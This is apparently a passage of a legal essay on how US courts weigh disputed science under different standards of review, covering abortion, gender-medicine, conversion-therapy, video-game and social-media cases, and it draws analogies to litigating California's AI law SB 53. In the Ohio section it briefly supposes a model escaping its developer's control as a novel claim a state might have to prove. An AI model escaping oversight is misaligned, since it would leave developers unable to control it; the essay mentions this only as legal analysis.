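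There was very little evidence of benefit. In at least five peer-reviewed studies of first-trimester abortions, the highest rate of major complications was below a quarter of one percent. Five women in Texas had died after abortions between 2001 and 2012, about one per 120,000 to 144,000 procedures. Childbirth was about 14 times as likely to be fatal, yet Texas let midwives oversee births at home. At oral argument, a justice asked whether the state knew of a single woman who would have received better treatment because of the admitting-privileges rule, and Texas had no such case in the record.

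The evidence of burden was much stronger. Texas had more than 40 abortion clinics before the law, and about half of them closed around the time the state began enforcing the admitting-privileges rule. Only seven or eight would have stayed open under the surgical-centre rule. The number of women of reproductive age living more than 150 miles from a clinic rose from about 86,000 to 400,000.

Alito argued in dissent that the timing of the clinic closures did not prove that the law had caused them. Some clinics might have closed because a doctor retired, the state cut funding or demand fell, and he thought the challengers could have produced direct evidence about each clinic. The cable companies had made a similar objection in *Turner*, where Kennedy left the causal question to Congress. In the Texas case, which the state lost, Breyer left that question to the trial judge.

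### June Medical and Dobbs

Four years later the Court considered a Louisiana law that copied the Texas admitting-privileges rule almost word for word. The trial judge found that it would leave one or two clinics for the roughly 10,000 women who sought abortions in the state each year. In *June Medical Services v. Russo* (2020), the Court struck it down by five votes to four, but only four justices endorsed Breyer's approach to the evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts joined them in striking down the law out of respect for precedent, though he had dissented in the Texas case and still thought it was wrongly decided. He rejected the weighing of benefits against burdens and quoted the "wide discretion" sentence from *Gonzales*. The four dissenters also rejected the weighing, so Breyer's method no longer had a majority.

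In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey*, removing the constitutional right on which these cases depended. Abortion laws now face rational-basis review. Mississippi had claimed that its ban would spare fetuses pain. The challengers cited an "overwhelming medical consensus" against that claim, but the Court still listed the prevention of fetal pain among a state's legitimate interests.

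*Dobbs* ended the use of *Whole Woman's Health* and *June Medical* as tests for abortion laws, but litigants in other disputes can still cite *Gonzales*. States can cite its passage on legislatures' wide discretion, and people who claim a right that the Constitution protects, such as free speech, can cite its passage on the courts' duty of independent review.

### Skrmetti: debate as a reason to uphold

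The part of *Gonzales* about state legislatures soon proved useful. In 2023 Tennessee banned puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for minors with gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's gender identity does not match their sex. Doctors there may still give minors the same drugs for other conditions, such as unusually early puberty.

In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the challengers said that every major American medical association supported their position. Tennessee relied partly on health authorities abroad. In 2020 a Finnish council called the treatment of minors experimental, and an English review found "very low certainty" in the evidence for puberty blockers. Swedish and Norwegian bodies reached similar conclusions over the next three years.

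The result depended heavily on the level of scrutiny. The trial judge blocked most of the law because he thought it classified people by sex and would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. The appeals court thought the law did not classify by sex, so it applied rational-basis review, the most lenient test, and reversed. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court 6–3, reasoning that the law classified by age and medical use, which call for only rational-basis review.

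Roberts wrote that Tennessee had found an ongoing debate among medical experts and that the ban "responds directly to that uncertainty". The challengers argued that the drugs carry comparable risks whatever a doctor prescribes them for. Roberts answered that they might be right, but that Tennessee might be right too, and that this possibility was enough to uphold the ban under rational-basis review. He also cited a 2024 English report, published after Tennessee passed its law, that called the evidence "remarkably weak". He used it only to show that basic factual questions remained open.

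Justice Thomas joined the opinion and added an attack on deference to experts. In a line that NewsNation's *Supreme Court upholds TN ban on hormone treatments, puberty blockers* quoted, he wrote that "courts should not assume that self-described experts are correct". He thought experts had no authority to override a legislature's choices. He also thought that doctors had not reached a consensus, and that leading figures in the field had let ideology influence their guidance. (Opponents of AI legislation question the motives of people who warn of catastrophe in a similar way.)

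Thomas argued that expert opinion has no bearing on what the Constitution means. If so, it should not matter whether doctors agree, yet he went to some length to show that they do not. He also cited *Buck v. Bell* (1927) as an example of the damage that deference to experts can do. But the Court in *Buck* upheld a statute, Virginia's forced-sterilisation law, so the case is at least as good a warning against deferring to legislatures.

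Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in full by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson and in most parts by Justice Elena Kagan, thought the law plainly classified by sex. She argued that intermediate scrutiny would merely have made Tennessee "show its work". Kagan agreed that a stricter test applied, but wrote separately and took no view on whether the law would pass it, because the evidence was extensive and disputed and the appeals court had never examined it under the right test.

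### Chiles: consensus is not enough

Nine months later Colorado lost a case despite claiming much stronger scientific support. In 2019 it had barred licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, defined as any attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The state cited mounting evidence linking the practice to depression, anxiety and suicide attempts, and 25 other states had similar bans. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged the law only as it applied to her conversations with clients. She did not dispute that Colorado could ban physical techniques such as electric shocks.

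The lower courts applied rational-basis review because they saw the law as a regulation of medical treatment. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight Supreme Court justices disagreed. Under Colorado's law, Chiles could help a client accept a gay identity or go through a gender transition, but not help a client who wanted to change in the other direction. The majority held that this was viewpoint discrimination, a particularly serious kind of content-based regulation. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny rather than striking the law down itself, but Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

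The justices in *Chiles v. Salazar* disagreed about how much weight a professional consensus deserves (opinions excerpted in Barnett and Blackman 2026). Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave it almost none in deciding how strictly to review a law on speech. "Medical consensus, too, is not static; it evolves and always has", he wrote. Not long ago, the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. He argued that, on Colorado's theory, a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients, and courts would probably have upheld the ban. He also cited *Buck v. Bell* as a warning about deferring to the prevailing professional view.

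Gorsuch did not examine whether conversion therapy harms minors, and he did not deny that a state can act when bad advice injures someone. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and the Supreme Court answered that a patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the professional breached a duty and caused an injury. Under its law, Colorado could punish Chiles for expressing a view without proving that she had hurt anyone. Legislatures that act before harm occurs cannot easily meet that objection, because they are trying to avoid waiting for proof of injury.

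Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, agreed that the law discriminated by viewpoint, and added that a law banning therapy that affirms a minor's identity would be just as suspect. But she wrote that a content-based, viewpoint-neutral law would "raise a different and more difficult question", because the Court has often applied less demanding scrutiny when there is no realistic danger that the government is suppressing ideas. Her concurrence could help a state defend SB 53, which does not dictate what developers conclude about risk.

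Jackson dissented alone. She thought Colorado was regulating a treatment and that the limits on speech were incidental. In her view, patients cannot sort through medical debates for themselves, so a state may hold licensed professionals to a standard of care, and any such standard favours some views over others. If the science changes, the legislature can change the law. She cited *Gonzales* to argue that states may act even when the science is uncertain. But in a footnote that Barnett and Blackman include, she wrote that if a state banned a treatment against the weight of medical opinion, a court should suspect that its real aim was to suppress speech.

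Commentators divided along the same lines. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argued that the decision sharply reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what practitioners say. *Doctors Can't Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* (2026), also from Bloomberg Government, welcomed the decision for freeing doctors and therapists from a "state-crafted consensus".

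### B. P. J.: uncertainty under intermediate scrutiny

Three months after *Chiles*, the Supreme Court relied on scientific uncertainty again in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), this time under a more demanding test than in *Skrmetti*. The case concerned state laws that limit girls' and women's school sports teams to students whose sex at birth is female. Everyone agreed that the laws classified by sex and that intermediate scrutiny applied. B. P. J., a transgender girl, had taken puberty blockers to prevent male puberty and later hormones. She argued that she had no physical advantage over other girls.

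The experts disagreed about whether people with the plaintiff's medical history have an athletic advantage. Her expert compared them to women whose bodies do not respond to testosterone and who have no such advantage. The state's expert said that differences in performance between the sexes appear before puberty and that puberty magnifies them. The appeals court had wanted more fact-finding, much as the *Turner I* plurality had.

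The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the states on this constitutional question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that B. P. J. would lose even if her expert was right, because the laws fitted the states' aims well enough in general. His second reason was that the science was unsettled, and courts should be cautious about striking down laws in such cases. He cited *Skrmetti* and *Turner II* and said that the scientific record did not "definitively establish" that the states and sports bodies were wrong.

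That wording makes uncertainty count against the challenger, although under intermediate scrutiny the government is supposed to justify its law. Sotomayor objected that the majority had borrowed the rule from rational-basis cases and relied on evidence from outside the record. Kavanaugh's leading example was an International Olympic Committee policy dated ten weeks after oral argument, so the parties could not have addressed it there.

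A state defending an AI law under intermediate scrutiny could find this passage more useful than anything in *Skrmetti*. But the passage was a fallback argument in an equal-protection case, and Kavanaugh did not say that it applies to laws that burden speech.

### How far the standard of review explains the results

One explanation for these decisions is that the quality of the science hardly matters and the standard of review determines who wins.

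| Case | What the experts disputed | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stenberg* (2000) | Whether a banned method was safer for some women | Undue burden | Challenger won |
| *Gonzales* (2007) | The same | Undue burden | Government won |
| *Whole Woman's Health* (2016) | Whether clinic rules protected women's health | Undue burden, weighing benefits | Challengers won |
| *June Medical* (2020) | Much the same | Undue burden | Challengers won |
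| *Skrmetti* (2025) | Whether a treatment helps or harms minors | Rational basis | State won |
| *Chiles* (2026) | Little, according to Colorado, which cited a broad consensus | Strict scrutiny | Challenger won a stricter review |
| *B. P. J.* (2026) | Whether some transgender athletes keep an advantage | Intermediate scrutiny | States won |

The two ends of the range fit the explanation well. In *Skrmetti*, the trial judge and the appeals court disagreed about the test and reached opposite results on the same law. *Chiles* is an even clearer example, because Colorado offered the same professional consensus in support of a single statute. The plaintiff accepted that the state could ban physical techniques, but when the state applied the statute to conversation, eight justices required strict scrutiny.

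The name of the test explains the middle cases less well. *Stenberg* and *Gonzales* involved nearly the same procedure, the same medical dispute and, at least nominally, the same test. Between the two decisions, the Court's membership changed, and so did its view of who should bear the risk of uncertainty. The quality of the evidence also mattered in *Whole Woman's Health*, where Texas could not identify one patient whom its rule would have helped.

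Critics argue that the Court uses uncertainty selectively. Bard (2026) compared *Chiles v. Salazar* with *Skrmetti*. In her view, the Court let Tennessee reject the majority medical opinion on gender-affirming care but would not let Colorado act on an equally broad consensus about conversion therapy. She concluded that the cases differ in "which outcome the Court prefers", not in the evidence.

Bard's comparison omits an important difference: Tennessee restricted drugs, while Colorado, in the majority's view, restricted words. It also does not explain the votes of Kagan and Sotomayor, who dissented in *Skrmetti* and joined the majority in *Chiles*. Their votes are consistent if justices should choose the legal test before they weigh the science. But Bard's case is stronger when it comes to how the justices choose the test. Six of them saw no sex classification in Tennessee's law and three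 thought it obvious, and after that choice the medical evidence had little effect on the outcome. *B. P. J.* also supports her argument, because the majority there accepted a stricter test and still gave the states the benefit of the doubt.

Liberal justices have been selective as well. Seven justices sat in both *Turner II* and *Gonzales*, and in each case they had to decide whether to accept a prediction or finding that Congress had made on disputed evidence. Stevens, Souter and Breyer voted to uphold the law on cable television but not the one on abortion, while Scalia and Thomas did the reverse. Kennedy voted to uphold both laws, and Ginsburg neither. The cases involved different rights and legal tests, so switching sides was not necessarily inconsistent. Still, a lawyer predicting how a justice will treat a divided record would learn more from the justice's view of the right at stake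 than from the justice's writing about deference.

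## Disputed research on violent video games

When a law restricts speech because of its content, a legislature usually cannot defend the law by picking one side of a scientific dispute. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the outcome depended on research into whether violent video games make children aggressive.

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if they also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors. Sellers faced fines of up to $1,000, but a parent, grandparent, aunt or uncle could still buy the game for a child. Trade groups for the video game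 and software industries sued before the law took effect, and the lower courts blocked it.

Seven justices voted against California's law, but only five agreed on how to treat the evidence, and Justice Scalia wrote their opinion. California wanted violence judged by the lenient test that lets states bar the sale of some sexual material to minors. Scalia refused because the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He cited *Grimm's Fairy Tales* and earlier scares over dime novels, films and comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham had told a Senate subcommittee that there were "no secure homes" as long as the crime comics industry carried on as it was. Since California's law regulated speech by its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny.

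### California's argument from Turner

California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that it did not need to. In *Turner*, the Court had let Congress act on a disputed prediction about local television. California argued that its legislature could likewise make a predictive judgment that the link existed, based on competing psychological studies.

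This stretched the idea of a prediction, because whether games make children aggressive is a question about present cause and effect that researchers can test. Scalia instead answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law, and that California's burden was "much higher". Because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", he wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Under *Turner II*, the same studies might have been enough to defend a content-neutral law.

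### The source of the rule in Playboy

Scalia took the rule about uncertainty from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* (2000). Cable companies scrambled sexually explicit channels so that only subscribers could watch them, but pictures or sound sometimes came through. In 1996 Congress told the companies to block these channels completely or show them only when children were unlikely to be watching, which regulators set at 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Most companies chose the night hours, so even adults who wanted the channels could not watch them for two-thirds of the day.

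Another section of the same act let any household ask for free blocking. Fewer than 0.5 percent of subscribers had done so, and the government took this as proof that voluntary blocking did not work. Few parents may have known about the option, or few may have had a problem to solve. The trial court found the record as consistent with a minor problem as with the government's explanation.

Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, held that in such a case "the tie goes to free expression". One side must lose if the judge remains unpersuaded. Kennedy placed that risk on the government, following *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), because giving officials the benefit of the doubt could leave in place laws that silence dissent. He had also written *Turner*, where he took a different approach to uncertainty. Scalia dissented in *Playboy* but relied on its rule 11 years later.

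The government had little evidence in that case. It had a handful of complaints from 16 years of broadcasting and an expert's spreadsheet estimating that 39 million homes with 29.5 million children could receive the stray signals. Nobody had checked the estimate with a survey. Congress had added the provision on the floor without a committee hearing. Kennedy wrote that the government did not have to compile a 10,000-page record or "delay in acting to address a real problem", but that it needed more than "anecdote and supposition".

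### What the Court did with the studies

California relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Scalia noted that every court to consider these studies had rejected them, and he agreed with the appeals court that nearly all the research showed correlation, not causation. The correlation could arise because aggressive children prefer violent games.

Scalia also thought the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". He said that preventing this was not a compelling state interest. Other studies found that children felt more aggressive, or made louder noises, for a few minutes after playing.

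Anderson's own testimony in a similar lawsuit further weakened the evidence. He had said that violent games and violent television had effects of about the same size, and admitted that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* or looked at a picture of a gun.

Scalia's point about correlation was less fair than his point about size. Justice Breyer's dissent cited experiments that randomly assigned people to play violent or non-violent games, which is the standard way to separate cause from correlation. Many such experiments are weak because they measure responses such as whether a child thinks of the word "explode", rather than violent acts such as hitting someone.

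### Underinclusiveness as a test of sincerity

A law is underinclusive if it leaves alone other sources of the harm it is meant to prevent. California had not restricted cartoons, games rated for young children or pictures of guns, although its own expert said they had the same effects as violent video games. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and considered that alone enough to defeat it.

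Scalia's reasoning was partly about motive. A legislature that believed its forecast would presumably act against everything that causes the same harm. If it singles out one medium, a court may suspect that it dislikes the medium or its ideas. Scalia said much the same about the exception for relatives, which he wrote "is not how one addresses a serious social problem". California let children have supposedly dangerous material if one parent, or even an aunt or uncle, approved, and it did not require anyone to verify the relationship.

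Under this test, a law's moderation can count against it. The exception for relatives lightened the burden on speech, but Scalia used it as evidence that California was not serious. Breyer saw the exception as a sensible default that left the decision to families. A legislature may also have good reasons to start with one source of harm and see how the law works.

A challenger could raise the same objection to SB 53's revenue threshold, asking why a smaller company with an equally capable model is exempt from the heaviest duties. The state has a reasonable answer as long as only very large companies can afford to train such models, but that answer gets weaker if smaller companies catch up.

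Scalia also thought the industry's voluntary age ratings had solved most of the problem. About 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy games rated for ages 17 and up, but he saw no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of improvement. Justice Alito replied that the industry had adopted the ratings under threat of federal regulation, a threat the decision might remove. In 2004, the year before California acted, 69 percent of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 had been able to buy these games. AI developers that already publish safety plans voluntarily could make Scalia's argument, and a state could respond with Alito's.

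### Alito and Breyer on deference

Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, voted to strike down the law only because its definition of a violent game was too vague. He thought the majority was far too confident that games were like books and films. Games were becoming more realistic, and he cited forecasts that players would soon wear vests that let them feel what happened to their characters. He urged judges not to dismiss "the judgment of legislators, who may be in a better position" to assess a new technology. He also feared that readers would interpret the decision as requiring evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable".

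Alito admitted he was not "sure" whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered constitutionally. Scalia replied that if Alito was unsure, California had plainly failed strict scrutiny. On that reasoning, uncertainty about a new technology always favours whoever challenges the law.

Breyer would have upheld the law. He also applied strict scrutiny, but he weighed the harm to speech against the law's benefits and thought the harm was modest. He cited studies that followed children over time, brain imaging studies and several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. With help from the Court's library, he listed the peer-reviewed articles in two appendices, 115 that supported the claim that violent games are harmful and 34 that did not. These totals exaggerate the number of independent opinions on each side, because one psychologist, Christopher Ferguson, wrote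 or co-wrote 12 of the 34, and Anderson wrote or co-wrote about 20 of the 115.

Breyer rested his case on deference to the legislature rather than on the number of studies. He wrote that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise "to say definitively who is right". Professional associations had that expertise, and several had warned that violent games could harm children. As a precedent for deference, he cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), although he had dissented in that case. By his account, the Court had deferred there to the government's national security judgments even under strict scrutiny. Scalia did not respond to the example, but he objected that most of the articles Breyer cited were outside the record and that a judge who could not say which studies were right could not find strict scrutiny satisfied.

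Breyer had treated expert disagreement differently in *Stenberg*, where he counted it against the state. But some scholars share his concern about the standard of proof. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell argued that the majority in *Brown* set a very high bar for social science evidence, perhaps too high.

### What researchers concluded afterwards

The American Psychological Association (APA) was one of the bodies Breyer relied on. In 2015 an APA task force again linked violent games to aggression but found insufficient evidence of a link to criminal violence or delinquency, according to PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015). Reporters and policymakers later cited the APA's 2015 resolution as evidence that games cause violence, including mass shootings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*.

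The American Psychological Association (APA) stated in 2020 that there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024) called this statement reasonable if read carefully, but argued that such authoritative statements can confuse the public. The APA still recognised a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*.

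Individual researchers still disagree, though over a narrower range. Hull and colleagues pooled 24 studies that measured physical aggression and accounted for how aggressive the children already were. They found that players of violent games became somewhat more aggressive over time, and Hull told Scientific American that the effect was "relatively small" but "not inconsequential". *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* also supports the existence of an effect but acknowledges that the typical effect "is not large". By contrast, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* put the long-term effect on young people's aggression near zero and associated the larger estimates with weaker methods.

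The argument was still going in 2026, when Lacko and colleagues defended a 2024 study in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* against a reanalysis by Teng and Bushman. The two sides disagreed, among other things, about whether to rate players' exposure to violence by the most violent of up to three games they played.

This later work supports Scalia's view that the effects were small, although it does not show that they are zero. The APA also qualified its position within a decade, which shows a risk in Breyer's approach. According to *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, most professional organisations based their first guidance on the precautionary principle, which favours protection when a risk is plausible and knowledge is lacking. Such a warning is advice about what to do under uncertainty,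 and a court that reads it as a finding about the size of the harm will overestimate the evidence.

### From a measurable effect to an unprecedented event

The rule about uncertainty depends on the kind of law, not the branch of science, so it applies to AI laws too. If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53's risk summaries, California could not win merely by showing that some respected experts fear a catastrophe while others do not. A bare percentage for the chance of disaster would also be open to Kennedy's complaint about the spreadsheet, unless the state could explain where the number came from and what harm it described.

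The criticism of the video game studies is harder to apply to AI forecasts. Children were already playing violent games, so researchers could measure the effect, and it looked small. Nobody can measure the effect of a catastrophe caused by a model that does not exist yet. A developer would argue that the state therefore has a weaker case than California had in *Brown*, because it has no example of the harm. The state would reply that California lost partly because its evidence suggested a trivial effect, whereas the lack of past AI catastrophes is poor evidence that the first one would be minor.

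*Brown* requires an "actual problem" but does not specify how likely a future harm must be to count as one. Kennedy's remark that the government need not delay gives some help to a state defending an AI law. *Holder* may help more, at least for the parts of the law that concern weapons, but a state has a weaker claim than the federal government to deference on national security.

Tests of current models are closer to the research in *Brown*, and they are open to the "explo_e" objection that what they measure is too far removed from real harm. A model that answers exam questions about dangerous pathogens has not helped anyone build a weapon. An experiment in which novices tried real laboratory steps with the model's help would be much harder to dismiss.

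## Disputed research on social media and minors

Since 2023, at least a dozen states have passed laws to protect children from social media. Some require platforms to check users' ages or get a parent's consent, and others restrict features such as personalised feeds, which choose posts by predicting what will hold a user's attention. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google, Snap and X, has challenged most of these laws in court. Its lawyers often cite *Brown*, the video game case, but the harms at issue in these suits are more serious than those in *Brown*, and scientists have much more data on them.

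### The evidence on adolescent mental health

In May 2023 the U.S. Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health, and states have relied on it in court ever since. The advisory reviews existing research, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the main studies in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). One study followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and adjusted for their mental health at the start. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor outcomes such as symptoms of depression and anxiety. Another study, of 10,904 14-year-olds, linked heavier use to poor sleep, online harassment and depressive symptoms, especially among girls.

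Two other studies are better at separating cause from correlation. In a randomised trial, people who gave up a platform for four weeks felt better. The improvement was about 25 to 40 percent as large as the effect of treatments such as self-help therapy. The other study compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times. Facebook's arrival was associated with a 9 percent rise in depression and a 12 percent rise in anxiety. The participants were adults in the first study and college students in the second, while most state laws are about younger teenagers.

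Murthy acknowledged that most of the research was correlational and that its results varied. He concluded that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. That is a precautionary standard, whereas under strict scrutiny the state must prove the harm.

In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, reviewed much of the same literature. It concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it thought some uses could hurt or help individual children. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because the research may show neither that social media is safe, which was Murthy's question, nor that it causes widespread harm, which was the committee's.

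Depression, anxiety and self-harm rose sharply among teenagers in several countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that the technology was a major cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers disagreed in a *Nature* review of the book. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt suggested and had found none, small ones or a mixture. She also suggested that the causation may run the other way, because young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently.

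Haidt has a good reply to the small effects found in experiments. A teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment on individuals could miss the benefit of everyone quitting together. This matters for legislation because a law applies to all children in a state at once. The Facebook study comes closer to measuring a group-wide effect, because whole colleges joined at about the same time.

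Larger studies in 2025 narrowed the dispute a little. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is evidence against Odgers's suggestion, although something else, such as trouble at school, could still have caused both. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about 35,000 adults before the 2020 presidential election. Compared with one week off the platform, six weeks off improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Both effects are small, and they were measured while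 other people kept using the platforms.

### Arkansas and Utah

Arkansas's Act 689 required large platforms to verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. Judge Timothy Brooks of the Western District of Arkansas ruled against it twice. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), a preliminary ruling, he leaned towards strict scrutiny but applied intermediate scrutiny, as the state had suggested, and thought the law would probably fail anyway. He blocked it permanently in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny in that ruling because the law regulated speech by content and speaker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Age-Check Law's Demise Threatens Others*.

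Brooks agreed with the state that "unfettered social media access can and does harm minors", but he struck down the Arkansas law because it was vague and poorly fitted to that harm. The state's expert witness, who specialised in age-checking technology rather than psychology, did little to help the state answer the vagueness claim. Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge* reported that the expert and a co-sponsor of the bill thought the law covered Snapchat, while the state's own lawyer argued that it did not.

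Arkansas appealed, and NetChoice listed the case as pending in the Eighth Circuit in August 2026. One of the state's newer laws would forbid algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to attempt suicide, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026). A platform could not tell whether it was complying with that law without knowing what its features cause, which is the question researchers dispute.

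In *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), a judge in Utah applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had not established a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health. He also thought the Surgeon General's advisory was more nuanced than the state's account of it.

### Ohio: one record and three opinions

Ohio's 2023 law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. In NetChoice's lawsuit over the law, both sides agreed to skip discovery and expert testimony, so no psychologist was questioned about the research. The judges relied on written exhibits, including the advisory and a few studies.

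The trial judge, Algenon Marbley, applied strict scrutiny, agreed with NetChoice that the evidence of harm was correlational, and struck down the law. On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed his decision 2–1. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Judge Eric Clay also applied strict scrutiny, and thought the law satisfied it. He accepted that much of the evidence showed "only correlation" but considered it stronger than California's evidence in *Brown*, because it concerned serious harms such as depression and body dysmorphia. He also relied on an earlier case about foreign nationals' spending on Ohio ballot campaigns, under which the amount of evidence a state needs depends on how novel and plausible its claim is. Clay thought the link between social media and children's wellbeing was "neither novel nor implausible", so he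 considered the evidence sufficient.

Parts of this are hard to reconcile with *Brown*, where the state had to bear the risk of uncertainty. Clay faulted NetChoice for not producing evidence that other media do the same damage, which comes close to asking the challenger to disprove the state's case. He added that NetChoice's attacks on the research would at most create a factual dispute. A factual dispute is normally a reason for a trial, but the court ordered judgment for Ohio.

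Clay's sliding scale would also be a problem for a state defending an AI law. Parents and doctors have worried about children and media for generations, but the claim that a model could escape its developer's control is much newer. A judge who found that claim novel or implausible could demand more evidence than Ohio had.

Judge Alice Batchelder voted with Clay but did not decide whether the law satisfied the First Amendment. She thought NetChoice had not addressed the law's full range of applications, which *Moody* requires in a facial challenge. She nevertheless gave the fullest account of the science. One of the studies Ohio had filed described "considerable uncertainty", with small or negligible links in meta-analyses and mixed results in experiments. It also raised the possibility that moderate use is better for some older children than none.

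Batchelder did not think these doubts helped NetChoice much. According to the advisory, many scientists worried that technology companies' failure to share data had made the harm difficult to study. It seemed odd to let the companies benefit from that difficulty. She also quoted a former Facebook executive, who told Congress that the company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" to make its product addictive. NetChoice did not contest the claim about addictive design. Like the cable industry's memos in *Turner*, the testimony came from inside the industry, which made it harder to dismiss. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their products, and if they withheld it, a state could use Batchelder's argument.

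Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied and, like Brooks, did not doubt that social media can harm children. But in his view, the Supreme Court in *Brown* had assumed that violent games were a serious social problem and still rejected a parental-consent rule. Ohio's law requires a parent's consent only once, after which the child can scroll all night. Ritz could not see how that would prevent lost sleep or depression. The law also covers sites that lack the features the state blames for the harm.

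Defenders of online speech criticised the decision. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called it an unusual setback for NetChoice. A commentary in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, on Techdirt, argues that Clay relied on an advisory that admits there is no causal evidence of harm. That goes too far, since the advisory cites the randomised trial and the Facebook study. The fairer criticism is that neither was about children under 16.

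NetChoice asked for reconsideration in July, calling the ruling "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026). On August 17 the appeals court said Ohio could not enforce the law yet, as MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reported.

### Florida: the same test and a different answer

Florida's HB 3 bans accounts for children under 14 and requires parental consent for those aged 14 and 15. It covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one feature the state considers addictive, such as endless scrolling. Because this definition depends on how a platform works and not on what people post there, judges have mostly treated the law as content-neutral.

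The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny and blocked Florida's HB 3 in June 2025. In November the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to let Florida enforce the law for the time being, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). The majority agreed with the trial judge that HB 3 was probably content-neutral, but thought its "limited restrictions" would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, according to a passage PYMNTS quoted. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, favoring strict scrutiny and writing that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all", as MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions* reported.

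On October 14, 2026, a panel of the same court unanimously overturned the injunction. According to White (2026), in *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets children's social media use*, the panel thought the law would probably survive because it did not burden substantially more speech than necessary to protect minors from "social media addiction". The case then returned to the trial court.

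Florida gained from describing the harm as addiction, because it is much easier to observe whether children spend hours a day on an app designed to hold their attention than to determine whether social media causes depression. Calling heavy use an addiction is still contestable, but the state can show that heavy use exists without settling the dispute between Haidt and Odgers.

### California, Mississippi and Georgia: rulings that avoided the science

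California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors a personalised feed without a parent's consent. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit left the feed rules in place. The court thought individual companies would have to prove that their algorithms express their views, because this depends on how each algorithm works. Research on adolescent health did not decide whether the feed rules took effect. The court did block a rule on displaying the number of "likes", which it considered content-based and likely to fail strict scrutiny.

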